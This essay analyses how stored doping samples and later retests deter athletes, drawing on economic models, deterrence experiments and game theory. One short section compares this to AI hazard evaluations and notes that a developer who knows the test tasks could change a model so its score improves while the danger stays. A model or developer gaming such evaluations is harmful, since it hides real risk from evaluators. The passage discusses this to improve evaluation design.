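# Deterrence by tests that do not yet exist: stored samples and secret methods in anti-doping, and what they suggest for AI hazard evaluations

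## Known tests, secret tests and stored samples

Doping is the use of drugs or methods that the rules of sport prohibit, usually to improve performance. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and sports bodies set up in 1999, coordinates the effort against it and publishes the rulebook, the World Anti-Doping Code. National agencies and sports federations collect urine and blood from athletes and send the samples to WADA-accredited laboratories. This work takes up more than half of the world's anti-doping budget, according to *The purpose and effectiveness of doping testing in sport* (Lauritzen and Solheim, 2024).

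Most samples are tested once. Some then go into a freezer for up to ten years so that a laboratory can retest them with better methods. Kuuranne and Saugy (2016) point out in *Retesting the anti-doping samples* that sports authorities have always presented this storage as a deterrent. The authorities hope that an athlete who could beat today's test will still hold back, for fear of a test that nobody has invented yet.

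### How a test finds a drug, and for how long

The body breaks most drugs down into substances called metabolites and excretes them in urine. Laboratories look for the drug itself or for metabolites that indicate it was taken. They usually detect anabolic steroids, which build muscle, with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass.

Doping is harder to detect when the drug is a hormone that the body also makes. Erythropoietin (EPO) prompts the bone marrow to produce red blood cells, which carry oxygen. The manufactured version is a medicine for anaemia that became popular in endurance sports. To tell manufactured EPO from natural EPO, a laboratory uses an electric current to pull the proteins in a sample through a gel. Manufactured EPO leaves a broader band, in a slightly different place.

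Either kind of trace fades, and EPO has a short detection window, the time after use during which a test can still find the substance. Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, measured this window in a trial with 48 trained cyclists. Half received weekly EPO injections for eight weeks and half received a placebo, and the laboratory did not know which cyclists had received EPO. The gel test detected about 81% of the EPO users two days after a dose, 95 to 100% between the third and sixth days, and about half after a week. It detected 18% on day 12 and none on days 13 and 16.

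A red blood cell lives for about 120 days, so a cyclist who stops taking EPO two weeks before a race still has many of the extra cells on race day, when, going by these figures, the gel test can no longer detect the drug. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping*, a review of how performance data might expose cheats, suggests that athletes may be exploiting this lag.

Athletes who know about a test can stop doping in time to pass it, or they can take less. The review *Altitude and Erythropoietin* reports that athletes switched to very small doses of EPO once tests for it appeared. Some athletes also run the test on themselves. In *The Independent Person 2nd Report*, McLaren (2016) defines "washout testing" as checking before a competition whether a doped athlete will pass there.

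WADA's main answer to short detection windows has been the athlete biological passport, introduced in 2009. The passport tracks an athlete's blood values over months and years and flags changes that are hard to explain naturally, so it depends less on catching the drug while it is still in the body. In the cyclists' trial, it identified 21 of the 23 EPO users whose records were complete. But small doses can evade the passport too. *Altitude and Erythropoietin* describes an experiment in which ten athletes took small doses twice a week for eight weeks and none were detected.

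All this planning assumes that the detection window will stay the same, but the window depends on the test as much as on the drug, so a new test can change it. Kuuranne and Saugy give the example of the steroid metandienone. A laboratory in Cologne found a new metabolite of it that was still detectable in urine 19 days after a single small dose. The laboratory's positive tests for the drug rose from about 12 to 15 a year between 2003 and 2005 to 68 in 2006, although it analysed nearly the same number of samples from much the same places. Presumably many of those 68 athletes had stopped taking the drug early enough to pass the older test.

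### Three ways to withhold the test

The simplest thing for testers to hide is the date of a test. Even athletes who know everything about the method then don't know when they need to be clean. Collectors arrive unannounced, and leading athletes have to tell the authorities where to find them. Repeated failures to do so count as a violation. Much of this testing takes place outside competition, because doping tends to happen during training. World Aquatics, the international swimming federation, reports that 4,073 of the 5,345 samples in its 2025 programme were collected out of competition.

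Surprise testing has limits, though. Lauritzen and Solheim, who both work for Norway's anti-doping agency, list predictable testing among the system's weaknesses and cite an estimate that uncovering all doping would take 16 to 50 tests per athlete per year. That estimate is plausible for a drug that is detectable for about a week, but no agency could pay for that many tests.

A second option is to hide the method. A laboratory may keep a working test entirely secret, or it may disclose that the test exists but withhold the details. The basic case for secrecy is that athletes then cannot work out when to stop doping to avoid detection. However, the method can leak, and it probably will not remain secret after its first few uses, since an athlete who faces a ban will want to know the evidence.

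Anti-doping bodies mix openness and secrecy. WADA publishes technical documents on the EPO tests, but when Heuberger and colleagues wanted to assess the biological passport, they could not get WADA's software and had to build an approximation in a spreadsheet. They object to such secrecy, arguing that the evidence behind a test that can end a career should be public to protect honest athletes and let other scientists improve the test.

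Storage works differently because the agency does not know the future method either. It keeps the sample so that, if a better test is developed, the laboratory can apply it to urine collected years earlier. Anti-doping texts call this re-analysis, or "sample retention and further analysis", but most people call it retesting. Insiders cannot leak a test that does not exist yet, nor can athletes rehearse for it. But an athlete may reasonably bet that the test will never be developed, or that nobody will select their sample for retesting.

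Kuuranne and Saugy explain that a retest applies the list of prohibited substances from the year when the athlete gave the sample. For most types of drug, that list also covers unnamed substances with a similar structure or effect. A new steroid that no list named and no laboratory could detect in 2007 could therefore still lead to a positive result years later.

### How storage grew

The first famous case came from cycling. Cyclingnews' *Bordry prepared to hand over Armstrong's 1999 Tour de France samples* recounts that French authorities froze urine from the 1999 race because no recognised urine test for EPO existed then. A French laboratory invented one, which came into official use at the 2000 Sydney Olympics. In late 2004 the laboratory began testing the 1999 samples as research to refine the method, according to Cyclingnews' *L'Equipe doping story opens can of worms*. The samples were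 anonymous, but journalists matched their numbers to the race's doping control forms, and in August 2005 *L'Équipe* reported that six of Lance Armstrong's samples contained manufactured EPO. Armstrong, who had won that Tour, confessed years later.

These samples were valuable to the researchers because the riders had had no need to hide anything, according to Cyclingnews' *Tour champion under the microscope again*. They give a rare look at behaviour with no test in force. The laboratory had already analysed samples from the 1998 Tour, and its director said that 40 of 70 showed EPO, according to Cyclingnews' *40 positives in 1998 Tour*. The director warned that this did not mean 40 different riders. Officials tested the stage winner and the race leader every day, so some riders presumably gave several of the 70 samples. The set also leans towards winners, which makes it a poor guide to the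 whole field.

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) then froze all samples from the 2004 Athens Games for up to eight years, and it has kept the samples from every Games since. Shortly after the Beijing Games, two laboratories developed a blood test for a newer form of EPO, and the first Olympic retest followed in 2009. Dozens of athletes lost their medals in later rounds of retesting.

The 2015 edition of the World Anti-Doping Code raised the limit to ten years for all sports. The International Testing Agency (ITA), which has run the Olympic programme for the IOC since 2018, dates the extension to after the 2016 Games in Rio. But the longer limit must cover those Games, because ITA (2023) also gives July 2026, ten years later, as the deadline for cases from Rio.

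Agencies can keep samples for at most ten years, and they keep many for far less time because freezer space, security and paperwork cost money. They choose what to keep based on which athletes and sports they think have the highest risk of doping.

### Detection and deterrence

Detection means catching people who dope. Deterrence means people refrain from doping because they expect someone to detect and punish it. One test can do both, but statistics show only detection, as positive tests, because deterrence produces nothing that anyone can count.

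This makes a low rate of positive tests hard to interpret. Leaving false positives aside, the share of tests that come back positive is roughly the share of tested athletes who are doping, multiplied by the chance that a test catches one who is. If 1% of athletes dope and the test catches all of them, 1% of tests are positive. If 10% dope and the test catches one in ten, 1% are again positive. A low rate could therefore result from successful deterrence or from weak tests, and it is impossible to tell which from the testing figures alone. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (2025), a simulation study, makes the same point about high rates, which could result from good laboratories or from athletes who are not afraid of them.

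Lauritzen and Solheim report that between 2012 and 2019 the number of samples worldwide rose by 35%, while the number of positive results rose by only 6%. They offer growing deterrence as a possible explanation. That could be right, but we would see the same figures if the additional samples came mostly from athletes who were unlikely to dope, or if athletes who doped had become better at timing their doping to avoid detection.

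Lauritzen and Solheim would like agencies to count tests prompted by suspicion and meant to catch someone separately from tests meant mainly to remind athletes that testing exists. The positive rate is a fair measure of the first kind, but measuring the second would require knowing how many athletes would have doped without those tests.

### The gap between positive tests and doping

An independent estimate of how many athletes dope would settle the question. Several exist, and nearly all are well above the rate of positive tests. That rate was 0.80% of 288,865 samples in 2023, up from 0.77% the year before, according to AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*.

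Most of the other estimates come from surveys. Since few athletes will admit to doping, researchers often use indirect questions. In one common design, a random device determines whether the athlete answers a question about doping or a harmless one, such as whether a relative's birthday falls early in the month. Researchers can't tell which question an individual "yes" answers, but they know the odds and can work out the share of dopers in the group. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, pooled 34 such studies. Among competitive athletes in samples that covered several sports, they estimated that 14.1% had doped in the past year (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 21.1%) and 22.6% had doped at some point in their lives (14.3 to 33.1%).

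These numbers are less reliable than they look. In the studies that checked, about 29% of respondents on average had not followed the instructions, whether from confusion, carelessness or a wish to protect themselves. People who answer at random push an estimate towards 50%, while dopers who lie push it down, and researchers rarely know which error is larger. The best-known survey, at two competitions in 2011, estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the athletics World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. Official tests at the same events were positive in 0.5% and 3.6% of cases (Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues, 2026, *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*). Both survey estimates call for some caution because they are close to the 50% that random answering would produce.

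Other methods give lower figures. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* reports a direct survey that estimated prevalence at 6.5 to 9.2% over the past twelve months, though direct questions probably miss some dopers. Chlebowska and colleagues cite an analysis of blood values, which do not depend on athletes' honesty. It estimated that 18% of athletes at an international athletics competition in 2011 had blood doped, and 15% at another in 2013. Lauritzen and Solheim note that published estimates for competitive sport range from 0 to 73% across all methods.

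Part of the gap arises because a survey covers a whole year, while a test covers only its detection window. Surveys also count athletes, while the testing figures count samples. The swimming federation's 5,345 samples came from 1,786 athletes, about three each, so in a programme like that a positive rate of 1% per sample could mean that up to 3% of athletes tested positive. That narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because even the American survey's lower figure is about twice that. It seems fairly safe to say that most athletes who dope in a given year do not test positive that year. These figures cannot show how many more would dope if nobody tested.

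### Hazard evaluations of AI models

AI hazard evaluations have a similar weakness. They test whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or deceiving its users. The developer or an outside evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks and scores the results, and the score may influence whether the developer releases the model and with what safeguards. A developer who knows the tasks in advance can change the model, or how it is tested, so that the score improves while the danger stays much the same, just as an athlete who knows a drug's detection window can stop taking it in time to test clean. Keeping a test secret avoids telling the tested party what to prepare for, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether the test is any good.

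## When a late and uncertain penalty deters

An athlete who dopes may profit within weeks, while a retest of the stored sample brings punishment years later, if at all. Economists usually analyse such choices with a model of crime that Gary Becker published in 1968, in which people compare what they would gain from an offence with what they would probably lose. *Pecuniary Disincentives in the Anti-Doping Fight* (Maennig, 2009) applies the model to doping, weighing honours and income against health risks and moral qualms. *Unsportsmanlike conduct* (Oxera, 2016), an article from an economics consultancy, concludes that to deter doping, the penalty times the chance of detection, as athletes see it, has to be larger than the gain.

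With a stored sample, detection takes two steps and the penalty comes late. The prospect of a retest therefore deters an athlete if

G < q × d × D × L

- G is the gain from doping.
- q is the chance that the agency keeps the sample and retests it.
- d is the chance that the later test then finds the drug.
- D is the discount for delay, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much a future loss counts today.
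- L is the loss if the test is positive, including the ban, the medals, the income and the reputation.

The right-hand side is the athlete's expected loss from a retest. Its terms are multiplied together, so if one is very small, the others hardly matter. For example, an athlete who is sure that the agency will throw the sample away after three months will not worry about a future test, even a perfect one.

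The condition omits the ordinary test on the day, which adds its own chance of a penalty, and it assumes that athletes care only about average outcomes, not about risk itself. It also has no term for conscience. Oxera points out that some people would refuse on principle to cheat, and that deterrence isn't aimed at them.

For everyone else, G varies widely. Oxera reports that Singapore paid about $753,000 for an Olympic gold medal in 2016 and Germany $20,000, while Britain paid no such bonus. In a 2012 survey, half of the American track and field athletes ranked in the national top ten for their event earned less than $15,000 a year from sport. A threat that deters one athlete may therefore be far too small to deter another.

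### The numbers that count are the athlete's own

All five quantities are beliefs. If an agency retests 30% of its samples but athletes think it retests 3%, they will behave as if q were 0.03. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review of research on sanctions, concludes that the perceived certainty of punishment influences behavior most. But *Arrested Development* (Pickett and Roche, 2016) argues that research has failed to support the usual assumption that people perceive a higher risk where the risk is higher. An agency could therefore expand its retesting and deter nobody new if athletes don't notice.

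In the condition, doubling the loss exactly offsets halving the chance of detection. Real people don't seem to treat certainty and severity as interchangeable. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research and found much stronger evidence that certainty deters than that severity does, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment*. *Subjective Beliefs, Deterrence, and the Propensity to Drive While Intoxicated* reports that a higher perceived risk of a police stop deterred some people from drink-driving, chiefly impulsive ones with little control over their drinking, whereas harsher legal penalties had no effect. If athletes are similar, longer bans are a poor substitute for retesting more samples.

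### The same penalty, seven years later

Suppose that doping is worth 100 units to an athlete and that the penalty for a positive retest is 800 units. The athlete puts the chance of a retest at 30% and the chance that it would find the drug at 50%. If punishment came at once, D would be 1 and the expected penalty would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 800 = 120 units. That is more than 100, so the athlete would stay clean.

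An athlete who discounts the future at 10% a year multiplies the punishment by 1/1.1 for each year of waiting. If it comes after seven years, D is about 0.51 and the expected loss is about 62, so doping is worthwhile. The expected loss would already have dropped below 100 after just under two years. To deter this athlete at seven years, the agency would have to raise the loss to about 1,300 or find a test that works 81% of the time.

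The result depends heavily on the 10% discount rate. At 2% a year, the expected penalty after seven years would be discounted to about 104, which is still just enough to deter the athlete, but it would stop being enough at roughly 2.6%. Economists don't have a good estimate of the right rate for punishments. Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2021) note in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* that people consistently discount losses less than gains, but that studies disagree on whether the rate for losses is positive, zero or negative.

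Offenders may also not discount delayed punishment at a constant yearly rate. In *Hyperbolic Time Discounting, Offender Time Preferences and Deterrence*, Loughran, Paternoster and Weiss draw on behavioural economics to argue that offenders may discount hyperbolically, meaning steeply at first and then more gently. They examined this using 478 students' responses to a drink-driving scenario. A common formula for such discounting is D = 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay in years and k sets the steepness. With k at 0.25, the first year of delay takes 20% off the weight of a punishment, and the eighth year takes only about 8% off what is left. For someone who discounts this way, delay weakens deterrence most in the early years, and keeping the sample for another year or two after that weakens it only a little more.

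### Waiting for a better test

The worked example slightly understates the case for storage, because it gives the immediate test the same 50% chance of success as the later one. Agencies store samples because today's test is worse. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* describes a trade-off between certainty and celerity. The longer a sample is stored, the more likely it is that someone finds a way to detect the drug, but the later any punishment comes. Waiting therefore raises d and lowers D in the condition.

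If today's test would catch this athlete 20% of the time (d = 0.2), immediately testing 30% of samples has an expected cost of 0.3 × 0.2 × 800 = 48. If d rises to 0.5 over seven years, the late retest has an expected cost of 62, so waiting strengthens the threat, though it is still too weak to deter. If d rises only to 0.3, the expected cost is about 37, and waiting weakens the threat.

At a discount rate of 10%, waiting another year strengthens the threat only if d grows by more than a tenth of its current value. Detection improves unevenly. Testing for the new metabolite of metandienone multiplied the Cologne laboratory's positive tests within a year, while tests for other drugs may not improve for a decade. Since d can never exceed 1 and D keeps falling, waiting must eventually stop strengthening the threat. Economists have tried to work out which retest date deters most. This trade-off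 applies only to the timing of the retest. Laboratories have to analyse every sample when it arrives, so storing samples doesn't delay punishment for doping that current tests can detect.

### Retired athletes and lasting gains

Delay also shrinks L, because a ban takes away only the competitions that an athlete still wants to enter. Suppose that 500 of the 800 in the example comes from the ban and the earnings lost during it, and 300 from the loss of medals and reputation. If the athlete has retired before the retest, only the 300 remains, and the expected loss falls from 62 to about 23. Seven years is a long time in most sporting careers, so many athletes could expect to have retired by then. The effect would be smaller for athletes who plan to rely on their reputations for work as coaches or commentators.

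The authorities also cannot take back some of the gain. The American shot-putter Adam Nelson lost the 2004 Olympic title to Yuriy Bilonoh of Ukraine, who had used steroids. Axios' *Doping cheats athletes of glory* (2017) recounts that Nelson received the gold medal in 2013, from an Olympic official outside a Burger King at Atlanta airport, and that he put his lost income at $2.5 million. Bilonoh did not necessarily gain the same amount, since sponsors in the two countries pay differently. But he had been Olympic champion for most of a decade, and no ruling could undo that. The condition therefore counts what the authorities can take back as part of L and what the athlete has enjoyed in the meantime as part of G.

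### Holding back part of the pay

One remedy is to withhold some of an athlete's earnings until the risk of a late positive test has passed. In a critique of the anti-doping system, Wolfgang Maennig, an economist and 1988 Olympic rowing champion, proposed higher fines for doping, with deferred pay to guarantee that sports bodies can collect them. Without deferred pay, a retired athlete may have spent the prize money or moved it abroad by the time a fine is imposed.

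Lenten, Smith and Bayer (2017), in *Adding conditional superannuation to the antidoping policy mix*, developed a version of this idea and tried it in a pilot experiment. ("Superannuation" is the Australian word for a pension fund.) Athletes would have to pay a percentage of their sporting income into a fund and would get it back some time after retirement only if they had never failed a doping test. Wu (2019), in *Three Essays on Unethical Behaviour and Deterrence Mechanisms in Contests*, adds that the payout could come late enough for laboratories to retest the old samples with modern methods first. The balance grows over a career, so athletes have the most to lose near the end of it, when a ban no longer deters them.

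Wu tested the fund in a larger laboratory experiment at the University of Adelaide, with 270 participants. They competed in groups of three over three rounds by adding up strings of numbers, with higher scores earning a larger share of the prize. Before each round they could cheat, which raised their score by 20%. One treatment had no penalty. In the others, cheaters had a 30% chance of being caught, and the penalty was a fine equal to that round's prize money, a ban from the next round, or the loss of a fund that held 35% of all winnings. Wu set the penalties so that each would have about the same expected loss.

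Without a penalty, participants cheated 87.2% of the time. The rate was 30.6% with bans, 17.5% with fines and 10.6% with the fund. Bans did worst only because about 60% of participants cheated in the last round, when there was no next round to miss. In earlier rounds, bans worked about as well as the other punishments. The difference between the fund and fines was small and could be due to chance. Wu suggests that people may hate losing money they already regard as theirs, which would favour the fund.

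The experiment did not include late detection, so it supports the claim about the end of a career better than the claim about late tests. *Conditional pension funds to combat cheating in sporting contests* (2020), the published version of the study, still lists coping with late detection as one of the fund's two main advantages, but on theoretical grounds.

People discount deferred pay too. Someone who discounts at 10% a year values 100 due in seven years at about 51, so the threat of losing it deters them only as much as the threat of losing 51 today. If the fund paid 5% interest, the figure would be about 72. An athlete who earns less than $15,000 a year also has little pay to withhold, and honest athletes would have to wait for their money too.

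### What criminologists know about speed

The idea that prompt punishment deters better goes back to the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria, but researchers have seldom tested it. In *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues observe that empirical studies only occasionally include celerity, the promptness of punishment. In *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), two criminologists writing about their book complain that most research overlooks how certainty, severity and celerity interact. This interaction matters because, under the condition, a delay that halves D weakens deterrence a lot when the other terms are large and hardly at all when q is close to zero.

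Field evidence is scarce partly because reforms rarely change only the speed of punishment. Buckenmaier and colleagues give the example of HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii that responds to each detected violation at once, typically with a few days in jail. Drug use and crime were reportedly lower in an early pilot. But HOPE makes punishment both quicker and more predictable, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

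Surveys can vary a penalty's speed separately, but only by asking about imaginary offences. Nagin and Pogarsky (2001), in *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats*, questioned 252 students at the University of Arizona about drinking and driving. The certainty and severity of the sanction predicted whether students would offend, but its swiftness did not. Severity also mattered less to students who lived more for the present, as one would expect if they discounted the future heavily. Nagin and Pogarsky (2004), in *Time and Punishment*, point out that offenders usually get the benefits of a crime at once and suffer the consequences later.

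### When waiting made people more honest

Tax authorities have a similar problem to anti-doping agencies, since they may audit a return years after the taxpayer filed it. Muehlbacher, Mittone and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty resolution in tax experiments*, studied the effect of this delay with 52 students in Trento, Italy. Each student earned €20 by solving crossword puzzles and owed €6 in tax, which they were supposed to put in an envelope. The chance of an audit was one in six, and evaders who were audited had to pay the missing tax plus a penalty of twice that amount. For 25 of the students, an experimenter rolled a die on the spot to decide whether to open the envelope. The other 27 knew that they would come back three weeks later for the roll.

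Students in both groups could expect to gain by evading. A student who paid nothing kept €6 and had a one in six chance of losing €18, an expected cost of €3. Discounting would make evasion slightly more attractive to students whose audit was delayed. Yet 59% of them paid in full, compared with 28% of those who faced an immediate audit. Among the evaders, the median payment was €4 in the delayed group and nothing in the immediate group.

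Muehlbacher and colleagues think dread is the most likely explanation. Waiting for a possible punishment is itself unpleasant, and earlier research had found that people often prefer to get an unavoidable unpleasant event over with. A taxpayer can't bring the audit forward, so the only way to avoid the worry is to pay the tax owed. An athlete with a stored sample is in much the same position, because they can't choose when it will be retested.

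Dread can be added to the condition as a separate term, W, so that doping is no longer worthwhile if G < q × d × D × L + W. Each year of delay reduces the discounted value of the punishment but increases W by adding another year of dread. In the worked example, the late penalty fell short by about 38. Dread equivalent to a loss of about 8 a year over the seven years, discounted at the same 10%, would close the gap.

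Whether dread lasts for seven years is much less clear. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a three-week delay takes about half a percent off a fine, so dread had almost no discounting to offset in Trento. A seven-year delay takes off nearly half, and people may well get used to the worry or stop thinking about it. The students also knew the odds and the exact day of the roll, which Muehlbacher and colleagues say may have kept the roll unusually present in their minds. Athletes have no set date and don't know the odds. The study had only 52 participants, so the size of the effect is also uncertain.

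### Late news and late punishment

A positive retest involves two delays, one before athletes learn that a test has caught them and another between then and the punishment. Buckenmaier and colleagues varied these delays separately in an experiment with 296 people at Harvard. Participants guessed which of 32 cards a computer had drawn, earning 10 units for a right answer and 4 for a wrong one. In four of the 28 rounds, they could cheat to guarantee the 10 units. Each time they cheated, they had a 25% chance of being caught, fined 10 units and suspended for one round. Cheating could also reduce a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

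People found out either immediately or two rounds later whether they had got away with cheating. Any punishment came either right after they found out or two rounds after that. The table shows the share of opportunities in which people cheated.

| | Punishment straight after the news | Punishment two rounds after the news |
|---|---|---|
| News at once | 38.2% | 53.2% |
| News two rounds later | 50.4% | 37.5% |

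People cheated least when everything happened immediately and when everything was late. If only discounting mattered, cheating would rise with the total delay and be highest when everything was late. If dread outweighed discounting, cheating would be lowest then and highest when everything happened immediately. Buckenmaier and colleagues conclude that punishment should be either swift, or delayed and combined with uncertainty, but they concede that neither theory predicts this pattern.

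A retest most resembles the bottom left-hand cell, where the news comes late and punishment follows promptly. People cheated in about half of cases there, more than when news and punishment were both immediate, although the difference was only marginally significant. If the disciplinary case drags on, the better comparison is the bottom right-hand cell, where people cheated least. The experiment is weak evidence either way, because the delays lasted a few rounds of a 45-minute session, everyone received their money at the end, and when the researchers analysed men and women separately, the differences were significant only for women.

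### Dread or lack of experience

Kogler, Mittone and Kirchler (2016), in *Delayed feedback on tax audits affects compliance and fairness perceptions*, offer another explanation of why waiting may increase honesty. They had 126 students in Vienna file taxes in 22 rounds, with an audit probability of about 15%. Some students learned after each round whether they had been audited, and the others learned only at the end. Students who had to wait paid an average of 69.5% of the tax they owed, compared with 50.6% for those who got immediate feedback.

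The gap grew gradually as the students with immediate feedback paid less and less. This could partly reflect a known tendency to cheat more for a while after an audit, either to recoup losses or because another audit seems unlikely. But when Kogler and colleagues left out the rounds just after audits, a large difference remained (68.9% against 53.3%).

Kogler and colleagues think the students with feedback were learning from experience. People tend to give a rare event too much weight when they have only read about it, and too little when they have watched many rounds go by without it. Afterwards, the students who had waited rated the chance of detection higher, at 4.2 on a nine-point scale against 3.2, and thought the fines more severe. But they also rated the tax authorities as less fair, at 4.7 against 6.4, and Kogler and colleagues warn that a sense of unfairness could make people less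 willing to pay tax in the long run.

How long a stored sample deters an athlete depends on which explanation is right. Dread would work as long as the sample is in the freezer and the athlete remembers it. An effect that comes from inexperience would fade as agencies publish retest results and athletes learn how often retesting catches anyone.

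## A game between an agency that stores samples and an athlete

The deterrence condition takes the chance and date of a retest as given. In practice, an agency chooses both within its budget, and athletes adjust their doping to what they expect the agency to do. Game theory is the mathematics of choices like these, which depend on other people's choices.

### Earlier doping games

The first game-theory models of doping included only the athletes as players. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2014), in *Nobody's Innocent*, trace these models back to 1992 and note that they often take the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Suppose two equally good athletes compete for a prize of 100, and a drug guarantees victory over a clean opponent. Doping raises an athlete's chance of winning from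 a half to certainty if the opponent is clean, and from zero to a half if the opponent dopes, so in either case it adds 50 to the athlete's expected winnings. If the expected penalty for doping is 20, both athletes dope, each still wins half the time, and each ends up with an average of 30 instead of 50.

Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi (2013), in *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, extended this game to any number of athletes. If the prizes fall by equal steps from first place to last, everyone dopes when the expected penalty is below a threshold, and nobody does when it is above. With unequal steps, some athletes may dope while others stay clean.

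*Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring* (Kirstein, 2009) models doping as an inspection game between an athlete and an agency. The athlete gains B from doping and incurs a penalty P if the agency tests. A test costs the agency C, and undetected doping does harm X, which the agency counts as a loss. If the agency always tested, athletes would stay clean, so the agency would stop testing to save money, and athletes would start doping again. The only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, is for both to act at random. The agency tests with probability B/P, which leaves the athlete indifferent between doping and staying clean, and the athlete dopes with probability C/X, which leaves the agency indifferent about testing.

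Suppose that B is 100, P is 800, C is 10 and X is 40. The agency tests one time in eight, and the athlete dopes one time in four. If the authorities double the penalty to 1,600, the agency saves money by testing only one time in sixteen, but the athlete still dopes one time in four. This contradicts Becker's model of crime. Kirstein explains that Becker assumed the enforcer commits to an inspection rate in advance. In the inspection game the agency makes no such commitment, so it tests less when penalties rise.

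Kräkel (2005), in *Doping in Contest-Like Situations*, asked whether it is better to test before or after a contest. In his model, two athletes of unequal ability first decide whether to dope and then how hard to train. Doping makes an athlete more likely to win and changes how hard both athletes train. A doper is also less likely to be awarded the prize if the rival is disqualified, since the same test may disqualify both. Kräkel found that if the drug is powerful enough, athletes are more likely to dope when the test comes after the contest. They train less in that case because a disqualification could make their effort pointless. A test before the contest removes that risk, so two dopers who both pass it train harder, and the prospect of that extra effort makes doping less attractive.

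The late test in Kräkel's model is no better than the early one, so waiting has a drawback and no benefit. A model of stored samples must let the test improve over time.

### Choosing when to retest

Goetsch and Salzmann (2018), in *The Role of Ex Post Audits in Doping Enforcement*, built such a model. They found that one mix of storage and retesting minimises doping, and that above a certain budget the agency wastes money and may encourage doping. The formulas below are a reconstruction that yields these results; the steps in the article may differ.

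The agency moves first. It announces that it will retest each sample with probability q after T years. The athlete, who knows both numbers, then chooses an intensity of doping x, anywhere from zero to a maximum dose γ. Nobody analyses the sample before the retest. The chance that the retest finds the drug is

xT/(γβ)

where β is the number of years until testing technology is complete, in the sense that it always catches the maximum dose. If β is 20, a retest after five years catches the maximum dose 25% of the time and half that dose 12.5% of the time. Heavier doping is easier to find, and so is doping from longer ago, because the test has had more time to improve.

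The agency has a budget M for each sample. Storage costs k2 a year and a retest costs k1. Both sides discount the future at the same rate r, and in this version they do so by simple subtraction: a cost or penalty that lies T years ahead counts for 1 − rT of its full value. The agency's spending then has to satisfy

k2T + q × k1 × (1 − rT) = M

For an athlete who takes the maximum dose and would lose L if the retest were positive, the expected loss is

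q × (T/β) × (1 − rT) × L

The term q × (1 − rT) appears in both expressions. According to the budget, it equals (M − k2T)/k1. Putting that into the expected loss gives

T × (M − k2T) × L/(βk1)

The agency wants this to be as large as possible, and only the part T × (M − k2T) depends on the date. It is zero if T is zero, because the test has not improved at all. It is zero again if T is M/k2, because storage has then used up the whole budget and left nothing for retests. The curve between these points is symmetrical, so its peak is halfway:

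T* = M/(2k2)

The agency should therefore spend half of its budget on storage. The other half pays for retests, which gives

q* = M × k2/(k1 × (2k2 − rM))

Suppose the agency has a budget of 100 per sample, a retest costs 200, storage costs 10 a year and the discount rate is 5%. The best time to retest is after 100/20 = 5 years, and the best probability of retesting is 1,000/(200 × 15) = 1/3. Together these use the whole budget, because five years of storage costs 50 and a one in three chance of a retest costs 1/3 × 200 × 0.75 = 50 after discounting.

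How much an athlete would dope also depends on what doping is worth. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the athlete gains 100 from the maximum dose and loses 800 from a positive retest, and that β is 20 years. Suppose also that each increase in the dose helps less than the one before, with a share s of the maximum dose worth 200s − 100s². The athlete raises the dose until a little more would add as much to the expected loss as to the gain. That happens at a share of 1 − E/200, where E is the expected loss at the maximum dose.

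| Budget per sample | Retest after | Share retested | Expected loss at maximum dose | Dose chosen, as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 years | 44% | 32 | 84% |
| 100 | 5 years | 33% | 50 | 75% |
| 100 | 8 years | 17% | 32 | 84% |
| 200 | 10 years | 100% | 200 | 0% |
| 240 | 12 years | 100% | 192 | 4% |
| 280 | 14 years | 100% | 168 | 16% |

Doubling the budget from 100 to 200 quadruples the athlete's expected loss, because the agency can both wait for a better test and retest more samples. An underfunded storage programme therefore deters very little.

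Storing every sample for five years and then retesting only a third of them also seems wasteful. Under the same cost assumptions, an agency with a budget of 100 per sample could randomly discard half the samples at the start, keep the rest for ten years, and retest them all. A doping athlete's expected loss would then be 100 instead of 50, as long as athletes did not find out whose samples the agency had kept. However, *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* points out that new intelligence about doping may arrive during storage, and the agency can use it to choose which samples to retest. This is a reason to store more samples than the agency can afford to retest, because discarding half at the start would lose some of the ones it would later choose.

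### When more money means more doping

With a budget of 200, the agency in the example retests every sample after ten years and has no useful way to spend more. Storing the samples for longer would weaken deterrence, because the weight that the athlete gives to the penalty would fall faster than the test improved. If the agency retested in year 14 instead of year 10, the chance of catching the maximum dose would rise from 50% to 70%, but the weight on the penalty would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The product of the two would fall from 0.25 to 0.21, and an athlete who would have stayed clean would start to dope a little.

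An agency that only wanted to minimise doping would store samples for ten years and hand back the rest of the money. Goetsch and Salzmann say that whether the incentive to dope increases depends on the agency's objective, and other objectives could easily lead an agency to store samples for longer than that. An agency that kept spending half of its budget on storage, as the formula recommends for smaller budgets, would keep samples for 12 years at a budget of 240 and for 14 years at 280. An agency that wanted to catch as many dopers as possible might also keep them for more than ten years, because the test keeps improving however much athletes care about the future.

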